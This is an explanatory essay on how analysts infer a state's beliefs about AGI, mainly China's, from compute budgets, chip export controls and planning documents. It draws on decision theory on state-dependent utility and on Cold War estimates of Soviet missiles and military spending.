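# Inferring a State's Beliefs about AGI from Compute Spending, Budgets and Planning Documents

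## What a state's belief about AGI is, and what outsiders can observe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Governments rarely say whether they expect it, how soon, or how much it would matter. Analysts have to infer these beliefs from the chips governments buy, the data centers they build, how they spend their money and what they write in their plans. Inferences about China are the most common and the most disputed.

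China's leaders have backed AI heavily for about a decade. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out to make China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. Yet the leadership's publications hardly mention AGI. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the plan of March 2026 is the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI at all. The mention is half a sentence long. In the translation that opens ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the country is to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", and the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reads the new plan as treating AI mainly as the leading driver of productivity. The leaders may expect AGI and keep quiet about it,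 or they may expect a very useful technology on the order of electricity and be funding AI for that reason.

### Arrival, timing and decisiveness

A belief about AGI has three components: whether AGI will arrive, how soon, and how decisive it would be for the power and wealth of whoever has it. A government can hold one without the others. For example, finance ministry officials might be confident that AGI will exist by 2030 and equally confident that every serious rival will copy it within months. They would then have little reason to fund an effort to develop it first. They would fund adoption in factories and hospitals instead, and to outsiders their budget would look much like that of a ministry where nobody had thought about AGI.

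The usual shorthand, "AGI-pilled", combines these beliefs. In a staged debate from early 2025 on whether China is racing to AGI, the newsletter ChinaTalk used the term for someone who thinks that systems surpassing people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains are possible and likely within years, not decades, and that this justifies large-scale investment. The definition includes both arrival and timing, and its claim about investment comes close to assuming decisiveness. A leadership could lack any of the three beliefs in the definition, and the policy implications would differ in each case.

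People also set different thresholds for AGI, and someone with a lower threshold can sincerely expect it sooner. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* defines AGI as matching or exceeding human performance across most cognitive tasks. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has put it at more than 80 percent of human capabilities. In a later speech, which Kyle Chan discusses in his newsletter High Capacity, Wu put it at human-level general cognitive abilities, with artificial superintelligence still to come.

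People sometimes use the term "AGI" without expressing any expectation about it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian examined a Chinese community site called "Way to AGI", which has had over two million visitors. Its hundreds of documents covered subjects from comparisons of graphics processors to making money from AI products, but Qian found only two articles about AGI as a concept. American usage has drifted too. In September 2026, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Specialists reserve "super intelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but an analyst would now learn very little from counting how often officials use the term.

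### Who the believer is

When someone asks how seriously China takes AGI, Qian suggests asking what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. China includes at least six groups whose expectations could differ.

Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, set priorities and seldom publish their reasons. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Party's commission on science and technology, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". Ministries turn priorities into programs. When the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made AGI a focus of one funding round, ChinaTalk notes, it also included the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and the projects aimed at data centers with only 1,024 graphics processors. Local governments in Beijing,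 Anhui and Guangdong have announced their own AGI initiatives, and CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another in Wuhan, an inland city with several networks of computing centers. State banks lend to the industries that policy favors, but they also want to be repaid. The trillion yuan that the Bank of China promised in January 2025 covers robots and new materials as well as AI models.

Company founders talk about AGI most freely. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has called it his firm's destination, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", but Robin Li of Baidu considers today's best systems far from AGI. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known venture capitalist, dismissed AGI advocates as delusional, then said about a year later that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI.

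An analyst who writes "China believes" obscures all of this and risks attributing one group's conduct to another. Local governments in recent years raced to build data centers to meet digitalization targets, often with little regard for demand, as a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan explains. A half-empty data center in a poor province may therefore be evidence of how local officials earn promotion, but hardly any evidence of what Xi believes. Meetings with leaders can also be weak evidence of their beliefs. Liang saw both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, but Chinese leaders meet many executives every year, and hardware and car makers had the best seats when Xi met Liang's group.

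Chinese planning runs from the top down, largely through official phrases. The Politburo chooses a phrase in a closed meeting, state media publish a readout (the official summary), and articles in the Party press explain what the phrase means. Every five years, the Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the State Council drafts a five-year plan from them, and the national legislature approves it. Ministries then write sector plans and open funding rounds. The State Council also issues plans that cut across sectors, such as the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy. Provinces and cities write their own versions, often with numerical targets. At every stage, people with their own budgets and careers decide what to do where the phrase is unclear. Ideas also travel upward. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*,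 whose title states its position in the dispute, dates the first local AGI initiatives to 2020, three years before the Politburo first used the term.

### What outsiders can observe

Nobody outside a state's leadership can directly observe what it expects from AGI. Outsiders see evidence from many people and organizations, most of whom produce it for purposes other than informing foreign analysts.

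| Evidence | Who produces it | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, speeches, readouts | Party leaders, State Council, ministries, state media | The discussion behind the wording |
| Budgets and state funds | Central and local finance offices, state investors, state banks | How much of an announced sum anyone spends, and on what |
| Procurement notices | Ministries, the military, state telecom firms, universities | Secret and informal purchases |
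| Import and export figures | Customs offices, chipmakers, licensing officials | Smuggling, sales through third countries, computing rented abroad |
| Construction | Local governments, data-center operators, satellite firms | Which chips are inside and how busy they are |
| Company accounts | Listed companies such as Alibaba | The books of unlisted laboratories such as DeepSeek |

States write official texts for an audience, so these texts are less direct evidence of belief than they seem. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's message to the Politburo about AI, writes that experts use Politburo study sessions to brief the leaders and that Xi uses them to signal the way forward to an industry. The public gets a summary of that signal. In July 2026 Xi gave a rare open speech on AI, asking how people should get along with "thinking machines" and mentioning "loss of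 control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, called this his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but still found it unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community. Omissions are just as hard to interpret. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the Chinese readout of the Trump-Xi meeting of November 2026 left out AI chips, which had been among the most closely watched issues beforehand.

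Trade figures seem more solid, but they have gaps too. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites data showing that American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2024. Those data exclude American sales through third markets, and Washington was tightening its rules throughout, so the fall is poor evidence of falling Chinese demand. Rented computing is a bigger gap, because a count of the chips inside China leaves out capacity rented abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access to data centers abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

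### The hardware in brief

Compute, the processing capacity on which AI runs, comes from specialized chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. Slow data delivery would waste a processor's speed, so makers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts consider this memory a key chokepoint for China's production of advanced chips. Chipmakers produce the processors with lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. Extreme ultraviolet machines print the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet machines can print patterns nearly as fine by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects.

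Developers use chips for training and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and it works best on thousands of chips with fast links between them. Inference is running a finished model for its users, which can be done in smaller, more scattered facilities. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, has fewer processing cores than the H100 it is based on but ample memory bandwidth, so it suits inference better than training. A fair but rough first guess is that big linked clusters indicate a bid for AGI and scattered centers indicate a plan for adoption. It is rough because newer training methods have models learn from huge numbers of their own attempts at a task, and generating those attempts is inference.

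An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. The ministry's 1,024 processors would need roughly 0.7 megawatts. Large training sites therefore require grid connections and substations that outsiders can often spot.

### The export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of leading AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of chipmaking tools. Nvidia designed slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. The bureau restricted those too in late 2023, and Nvidia followed with the H20. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. The outgoing Biden administration issued a global licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The Trump administration restricted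 the H20 that spring, then approved it in the summer in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved license applications for the more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions on supply, security and testing. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need licenses to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), the latest rule, dated 16 November, restricts Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, requires licenses for exports to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

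These dates matter for interpreting almost any Chinese decision about compute since 2022. A company that buys two years' worth of chips may expect AGI or further export controls. A state fund for domestic chipmaking may serve an AGI program, but self-reliance was already policy, and CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls clearly accelerated it. Small clusters are also ambiguous. In ChinaTalk's debate, one participant attributes them to a chip shortage, while the other replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but no one there is convinced enough to gather them in one place.

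### Why the answer matters

Much of Washington's case for chip controls depends on what Beijing believes about AGI. If Beijing expects AGI soon and thinks it will be decisive, the controls delay what it wants most, and it will go to great lengths to get around them. If Beijing mainly wants more productive factories, the controls still cost American firms sales and push China to make its own chips, but they add less to security. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would accept none going, but that the Chinese would then "make them themselves", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He also announced, without giving details, that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" on AI. What Xi would give up for them presumably depends on what he thinks the technology will become.

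A state's beliefs about AGI can also change, and a state that comes to believe in it late may be dangerous. ChinaTalk quotes the American policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who said on a podcast in December 2025 that China's government did not strike him as AGI-pilled. He was glad, because a country that comes late to the idea has to pay more to catch up. American officials who tell Beijing that AGI will decide the century might help to change its mind.

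Officials in Beijing face the same problem when they try to judge what Washington believes about AGI. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, calls the American lead in AI the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Brookings puts the AI spending that four American companies have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. Officials in Beijing have to decide whether these facts reflect a conviction in Washington about AGI or the four companies' commercial hopes.

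## How spending is turned into a claim about belief

Analysts in Beijing who read American budgets and analysts in Washington who read Chinese ones tend to assume that no government would spend so much on computing unless it expected something extraordinary in return. That inference holds only if nothing ordinary would justify the sum. A little algebra helps show how much an outsider must already know before a budget becomes evidence about AGI.

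### One budget, many beliefs

Suppose a government is deciding how much to spend on compute for the most capable models. Call the amount x. The government considers four things:

- p, the chance that AGI will arrive
- V, the prize, meaning what it would be worth to get AGI ahead of rivals
- k, how far extra spending raises the chance of winning that prize
- b, the ordinary industrial return, from cloud services, better factories and so on

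It then picks the x that maximizes

pV·k·ln(x) + b·ln(x) − x

The first term is the expected gain from the race to AGI, the second is the ordinary return, and the last is the cost. The natural logarithm, ln, grows by the same amount every time x doubles, so each extra billion adds less than the one before. With k at 0.01, doubling the budget raises the chance of winning by about 0.7 percentage points, whether from $10 billion to $20 billion or from $100 billion to $200 billion.

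The government should keep spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar. An extra dollar brings in (pVk + b)/x, and setting this equal to one gives

x = pVk + b

The best budget is therefore an AGI part plus an ordinary part, and outsiders see only the total.

If the total is $100 billion, the prize is $10 trillion and k is 0.01, each percentage point of p adds $1 billion to the budget. If the ordinary return b is $95 billion, AGI accounts for the remaining $5 billion, and p is 5 percent. If b is $20 billion, p is 80 percent. The same spending could therefore come from a government that thinks AGI is unlikely or from one that thinks it is very likely. Two analysts may disagree about what a government believes because they have different estimates of the returns from cloud computing.

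The prize and the value of trying harder are just as uncertain. All the governments in this table spend $100 billion:

| p | V | k | b | What the government thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 trillion | 0.01 | $95 billion | AGI is unlikely, but data centers pay |
| 80% | $10 trillion | 0.01 | $20 billion | AGI is likely and worth racing for |
| 8% | $100 trillion | 0.01 | $20 billion | AGI is unlikely, but the prize is enormous |
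| 100% | $10 trillion | 0.0005 | $95 billion | AGI is certain, but spending more hardly helps to win it |

The last row resembles the case of the finance ministry that expects every serious rival to copy AGI within months. Spending also depends on when a government expects AGI to arrive. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a benefit 20 years away is worth a little over a third of what it would be worth today, so a government that expects AGI late can have the same budget as one that doubts it will come at all.

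Tracking the budget over several years is of limited help. If it rises from $100 billion to $130 billion, the government may have become 30 percentage points more confident about AGI, or it may have found $30 billion worth of new uses for ordinary AI. The model is also crude, since it treats a state as one person with one budget and uses a logarithm mostly to keep the algebra short. But a more realistic model would contain more unknowns, and an analyst would still have only one number to infer them all from.

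### When a government cannot buy what it wants

The model so far assumes that the government can buy as much compute as it likes. Chinese buyers have not been able to since October 2022. Suppose export controls cap spending at $60 billion. Governments that would like to spend $60 billion, $100 billion or $300 billion will all spend $60 billion, so an outsider learns only that the government wanted to spend at least that much.

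To infer from a lower bound on desired spending that Beijing gives AGI at least a certain probability, an analyst also has to set upper limits on the ordinary return b, on V and on k. With the prize and k as before, spending $60 billion implies that p is at least 40 percent if b is $20 billion, but p could be zero if b is $60 billion.

The analyst also has to check whether the cap is limiting spending. If buyers pay well above the list price, smuggle chips or rent capacity abroad, they probably want more compute than they can get legally. If licensed chips go unsold, something other than the cap is holding spending down. Beijing has also limited purchases of Nvidia chips itself, and the analyst has to explain that limit as a government choice rather than treat it as an outside constraint.

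Scarcity can also take the form of higher prices. In this model, a government that has to pay twice as much per chip buys half as many chips and spends the same amount as before. The logarithm turns the price into a separate constant, which doesn't affect how much the government chooses to spend. An analyst who counted chips would think the government's interest had halved, even though its spending hadn't changed. A different curve in place of the logarithm would give a different result, but chip purchases and spending would still change by different proportions, so the analyst's conclusion would depend on which one they measured.

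### Why choices alone cannot separate belief from value

The economic theory of revealed preference, applied to belief, holds that an observer can infer what people believe from what they choose. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed in the early twentieth century that a person's bets reveal the probabilities they assign to events. In 1954 Leonard Savage gave the idea its standard form. He proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one scale of value. His proof seemed to let an observer infer people's beliefs from their choices without asking them anything.

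The proof has a gap, which economists call the problem of state-dependent utility. A "state" here is a way the world might turn out, not a country. Savage's method gives the right probabilities only if money is worth the same to the person however things turn out. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2017) gives the example of a local expert on a foreign election. She is convinced a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She won't bet on him, so an observer who goes by her bets will conclude that she expects him to lose.

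A leadership that expected AGI to end its rule, no matter what it bought beforehand, would spend nothing on the race and look like a leadership of skeptics. Baccelli distinguishes events that people ignore because they think them impossible from events that people ignore because nothing they could win would matter if those events happened. Savage's method treats both as impossible. An analyst who takes the absence of an AGI program as proof of disbelief also fails to separate the two.

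The distortion also occurs in milder cases. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovering. But she might value money more if he were well and they could spend it together. If a dollar were worth nine times as much to her in that case, her indifference would imply that she thinks his chance is only 50 percent. An observer cannot tell from her choice which of the two she believes.

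*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the general proof, which takes one line of algebra. Multiplying the probability of each outcome by some number, and dividing the value of payoffs in that outcome by the same number, leaves every expected value unchanged, and therefore every choice. For example, choices that seem to show even odds also fit someone who gives an event one chance in three but values payoffs half as much if the event doesn't happen. In the spending model, an analyst can likewise halve p and double V without changing the budget.

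Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, concludes that the probabilities economists derive from choices depend on an unstated convention about value and need not represent anyone's beliefs. Savage wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was "serious" but that he was "willing to live with it" until something better came along.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggest that if someone behaves as an expected-utility maximizer would, the best explanation is that they really have the corresponding beliefs and desires. That may be a good reason to think a government has some p and some V, but it doesn't help much in finding out which, since many pairs explain the budget equally well.

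*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) reports that early theorists thought the true probabilities don't matter so long as the model predicts what people will choose. This may be right for predicting next year's chip orders, but it fails when circumstances change. If a breakthrough convinced the two governments from the table with a b of $20 billion that AGI is certain, the one that already gave it 80 percent would raise its budget from $100 billion to $120 billion. The one that gave it 8 percent but saw a $100 trillion prize would go from $100 billion to just over $1 trillion. Anyone worried about a state that comes late to believing in AGI needs to know which kind of government they are dealing with, but they can't tell from the budgets before the breakthrough because the two are the same.

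### What would separate them

Kenneth Arrow claimed that when people insure irreplaceable things such as health, observation could never separate their tastes from their beliefs. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, replied that it could, with richer data. Their example is a football fan choosing between the stadium and the television. If the fan would go to the stadium only when the forecast put the chance of rain below 10 percent, that threshold shows how much they mind getting wet, whatever they privately expect of the weather. Knowing this, an observer can infer the fan's own belief about rain from their actual choices.

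For a government, the equivalent question is what it would spend if it knew that AGI would arrive by 2030. Officials sometimes face such questions in war games or unofficial dialogues. Their answers are statements, not spending decisions, but Baccelli argues that any full solution has to go beyond choices in this way. Even then, the inferred probability may depend on the method. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, Karni and Schmeidler's approach yields a unique probability, but not always the one that the older theorems yield from the same preferences.

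Tsakas still relies on choices but changes what the person bets on. In his example the paralyzed husband is in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she won't care which one he got. Her feelings about his health therefore don't affect her bets on drug or placebo if one set counts only if he recovers and the other only if he doesn't. An observer who has both sets of bets can calculate what she believes about his recovery. Nobody can offer the Politburo such bets, but an analyst can still look for cases where the awkward assumption is easiest to defend. Unlike a data center, an expensive, well-rehearsed plan for shutting down a runaway superhuman system has almost no ordinary uses, so b is close to zero and the AGI part must justify most of the cost. The analyst would still not know how that part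 divides between p and V.

Unlike an ordinary bettor, a government that funds AI research may also influence the outcome it is betting on. Economists call this moral hazard. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the example of an archer who can win $100 by missing the target. If he takes the bet, we learn little about how good a shot he thinks he is, because he can miss on purpose. A government might likewise spend heavily on AGI because it expects AGI to come anyway, or because it thinks AGI will come only if somebody pays for it. Jacques Drèze and Karni have both argued that this influence over events allows an observer to identify beliefs after all. Baccelli shows that in general it isn't enough, at least when the observer sees only the bets and not the actions behind them.

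### Combining several observations

One budget is weak evidence of what a state believes, so analysts add other observations. They typically weigh each one by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above one raises the odds of the hypothesis, a ratio below one lowers them, and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged.

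The numbers in the following table are made up for illustration. The analyst starts by giving a 20 percent chance, or odds of one to four, to the hypothesis that a leadership expects decisive AGI soon.

| Observation | Probability if the leadership expects decisive AGI soon | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Updated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 20% |
| A large chip fund | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 22% |
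| Limits on foreign chips | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 9% |
| No centralized compute | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 5% |

Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by the three ratios gives odds of about 0.05, a chance of just under 5 percent. The chip fund would get the most press attention, but it barely changes the estimate, because a government that only wanted its own chip industry would probably set one up too. That motive is an example of the ordinary return b, and the more ordinary reasons there are for an action, the closer its ratio is to one.

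The result also depends on the starting probability. An analyst who began at 50 percent and accepted every ratio in the table would end at 16 percent, more than three times the earlier result. Analysts who agree completely about the evidence can therefore still disagree about what Beijing believes.

The multiplication has a more serious flaw. It is valid only if the observations are independent once we know what the leadership believes. Chip scarcity breaks this condition, because it can lead to both of the last two observations. A government that believes in AGI but has few chips has little to centralize. It may also want to wean its companies off a foreign supply that Washington could cut. Suppose that scarcity and plenty are equally likely, whatever the leadership believes, and that the probabilities look like this:

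| | When chips are scarce | When chips are plentiful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers limit foreign chips | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Believers have no centralized compute | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Non-believers limit foreign chips | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Non-believers have no centralized compute | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The chance of seeing both observations from a believing leadership is 16 percent. Multiplying the averages from the earlier table gives only 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5), because it ignores that the two observations tend to occur together when chips are scarce. The chance of seeing both from a non-believing leadership is 57 percent either way. Using 16 percent raises the final estimate of the probability of belief from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

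An analyst who already knows that chips are scarce should use only the "scarce" column. A leadership that believes in AGI would then produce both observations about 32 percent of the time, and the final estimate is 13 percent. More than half of the apparent evidence against belief was evidence of a chip shortage that everyone already knew about. It is easy to make the same mistake with news coverage by counting ten articles about one idle data center as ten observations.

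### Talk and costly signals

If choices can't fully reveal beliefs, outsiders also have to consider what governments say. Economists and political scientists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct consequences for the sender and commits them to nothing. A government that wants to attract investors and engineers may exaggerate its confidence about AGI, while one that fears tighter export controls may play it down. A promise to "explore pathways" toward AGI, with no date or budget, is close to cheap talk because no one could show that the government had broken it.

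A costly signal is harder to fake. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their signals credible abroad. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their citizens will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by paying up front for something, such as mobilizing troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

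*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and adds two mechanisms to Fearon's. Installment costs fall due later, as with a lasting commitment to account for the chips in data centers. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time, as with investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret. Most of the report's examples are ways of showing responsible conduct and would do little to show that a government expects AGI, but the categories still help in judging an investment.

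A data center is a sunk cost, but also a reducible one, because the owner can rent out the capacity. An investment is more informative about belief in AGI the more a government without that belief would lose by copying it. In the spending model, a government that sees no chance of AGI would choose to spend b. If b is $95 billion, raising its budget to $100 billion to look as if it believed in AGI would leave it only about $130 million worse off, because the extra data centers nearly pay for themselves. If b is $20 billion, doing so would leave it about $48 billion worse off, so the same $100 billion budget is more informative. Even then, the government might accept the loss if it stood to gain more from convincing others that it believes in AGI.

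An investment also has to be visible to count as a signal, and the sender has to expect someone to be watching. CSET warns that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A cloud company that builds a data center to serve its customers may not be trying to tell a foreign ministry anything. Its investors' hopes, which market prices partly reflect, are also not its government's. A secret purchase isn't a signal, but if outsiders find out about it, it can be better evidence than a signal because nobody made it to impress an audience.

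Costly signals don't remove the original ambiguity. In Fearon's account, leaders are trying to communicate how much they care about an outcome, which is closer to V than to p. If a government publicly burned $48 billion, its rivals could reasonably conclude that it took the race for AGI seriously. They still wouldn't know whether it thought AGI was likely, or thought it unlikely but was terrified of coming second.

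## A case with a known answer: American estimates of Soviet missiles and military spending

Nobody can yet check what Beijing believes about AGI. American analysts faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when they inferred Soviet intentions from factories and budgets, but satellites, spies and Soviet officials later supplied many of the answers. The analysts were badly wrong about Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961, and in the 1970s they argued over what Soviet military spending showed about Moscow's aims.

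### From factory output to a missile forecast

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it put the first two satellites into orbit. American intelligence agencies gave their joint view in National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA coordinated at the time. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), they judged that the Soviet Union was giving the missile extremely high priority and might already be running a crash program. They defined a "substantial operational capability" as 500 missiles with trained crews at finished launch sites, and noted that the number was arbitrary. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* estimated that the Soviet Union would reach it between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The forecast described what Soviet industry could probably produce, and nobody had seen an operational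 launch site.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. He could have said this whether or not it was true, but in June a CIA paper treated it as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 1975), a history written for the CIA.

Soviet testing soon cast doubt on the idea that the Soviets had a crash program. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but by late August it had counted only 15. The agencies concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace and tried to estimate how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted. This looked like a trick in Congress, where a defense secretary had testified a year earlier that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded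 to know why the basis for the estimates had changed.

The new measure still depended on assumptions about factory output. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) forecast 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low figures were based on the assumed output of one plant and the high figures on that of two. The agencies also calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need to cripple American bomber bases. They warned that the results were especially sensitive to any difference between their assumptions and those of Soviet planners.

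The table compares the forecasts with the numbers that analysts established later in the 1960s.

| ICBM launchers | Actual number | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

### Why the agencies disagreed

The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, issued in August 1960, acknowledged that the agencies had no direct evidence of the rate of Soviet missile production. The director of central intelligence favored a forecast of 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Army and Navy 200, and the Air Force 700. Air Force intelligence thought that Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build whatever that took.

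Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in that estimate and say the footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force ran America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, so a high estimate of the Soviet force strengthened its case for funding. The Army and Navy competed with it for that funding and had reason to prefer a low estimate. The Army and Navy still came closest to the truth, so a service's motive doesn't show that its estimate was wrong.

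The Army also had a good argument. The agencies had looked hard for launch sites and found none outside the test ranges, and Army intelligence held that dismissing this failure as insufficient evidence led to overestimates. The Air Force replied that the search had missed the sites. U-2 spy planes had in fact left large parts of the Soviet Union unphotographed.

A failed search is stronger evidence against a large program than against a small one. A force of 140 launchers would need about 18 complexes if each had eight, a layout that American analysts assumed in 1961. Suppose that photographs covered only a fifth of the likely regions and that the complexes were scattered at random. The chance of missing all 18 would be under 2 percent, while the chance of missing all the complexes in a program with three would be about half. Camouflage would raise both figures, but the failed search would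 still favor the smaller program. CIA analysts had a similar reason to doubt that the Soviet force was large. They had asked American contractors what building missile sites involved, and calculated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers. They assumed that the Soviets built missile sites roughly as Americans did, and in this case the assumption led them toward the right conclusion.

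### What the satellites showed

In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union taken from orbit. Better photographs in the summer of 1961 showed two ICBM complexes. Meanwhile Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, had told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax that Khrushchev wanted to promote.

The estimates fell quickly. In June 1961 the agencies' joint figure for mid-year was still 50 to 100 launchers, though the Army and Navy said "a few" and the Air Force said at least 120. In September the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the joint figure to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50. The agencies believed they had good coverage of just over half of the regions where missiles were most likely to be.

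The agencies were right that the Soviets were testing an ICBM but wrongly expected them to deploy it widely. The missile, which Americans called the SS-6, was huge and used fuel that couldn't stay in its tanks for long. The September estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The SS-6 also remained the main booster for the Soviet space program, so its tests served that program too. The outside experts had considered in 1959 that the tests might have this other use, but they still didn't doubt that the Soviets would deploy the missile.

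The missile gap is therefore a clear case of mistaking capacity for intention. But Soviet leaders' aims were larger than their small force of 1961 suggested. The agencies still believed that they wanted several hundred launchers, and now forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that includes the actual 91. A later estimate in the State Department's published records gives 205 to 235 for mid-1964, and by October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500. An analyst who saw four launchers in 1961 and concluded that Soviet leaders had little interest in ICBMs would have misjudged their aims more badly than the Air Force did. American forecasters did overcorrect, and for much of the 1960s they predicted too few Soviet ICBMs, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1974.

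### Pricing the Soviet military

By then satellites could count most Soviet weapons fairly well. What the weapons cost was harder to establish. Moscow published a single figure for defense each year, and almost nobody in the West believed it. The CIA made its own estimate with what it called the building-block method. Analysts counted the forces, put a price on each item and added up the results:

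spending = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

Each n is a quantity, such as the number of tanks built in a year, and each p is the price of one. Analysts often estimated what a weapon would cost to build in an American factory, then converted the dollars to rubles using ratios based on the few Soviet prices they knew. They added spending on pay, fuel, maintenance and research. The burden of defense was the total divided by gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the economy produced.

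A made-up example shows how much an estimate in rubles depends on the conversion from dollars. Suppose the Soviets build 500 missiles that would cost $10 million each in the United States, or $5 billion in total. If Soviet industry needs 0.4 rubles to produce a dollar's worth of missile, the missiles cost 2 billion rubles. If it needs 0.8 rubles, the same 500 missiles cost 4 billion.

In 1976 the CIA made a correction of this kind, raising its estimate of Soviet defense spending from 6–8 percent of GNP to 11–13 percent. It had learned that Soviet weapons cost far more rubles than its analysts had assumed. The CIA said that most of the increase came from prices, not from a larger count of weapons, and that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it had thought. Its separate estimates of what Soviet forces would cost in dollars hardly changed, because those used American prices.

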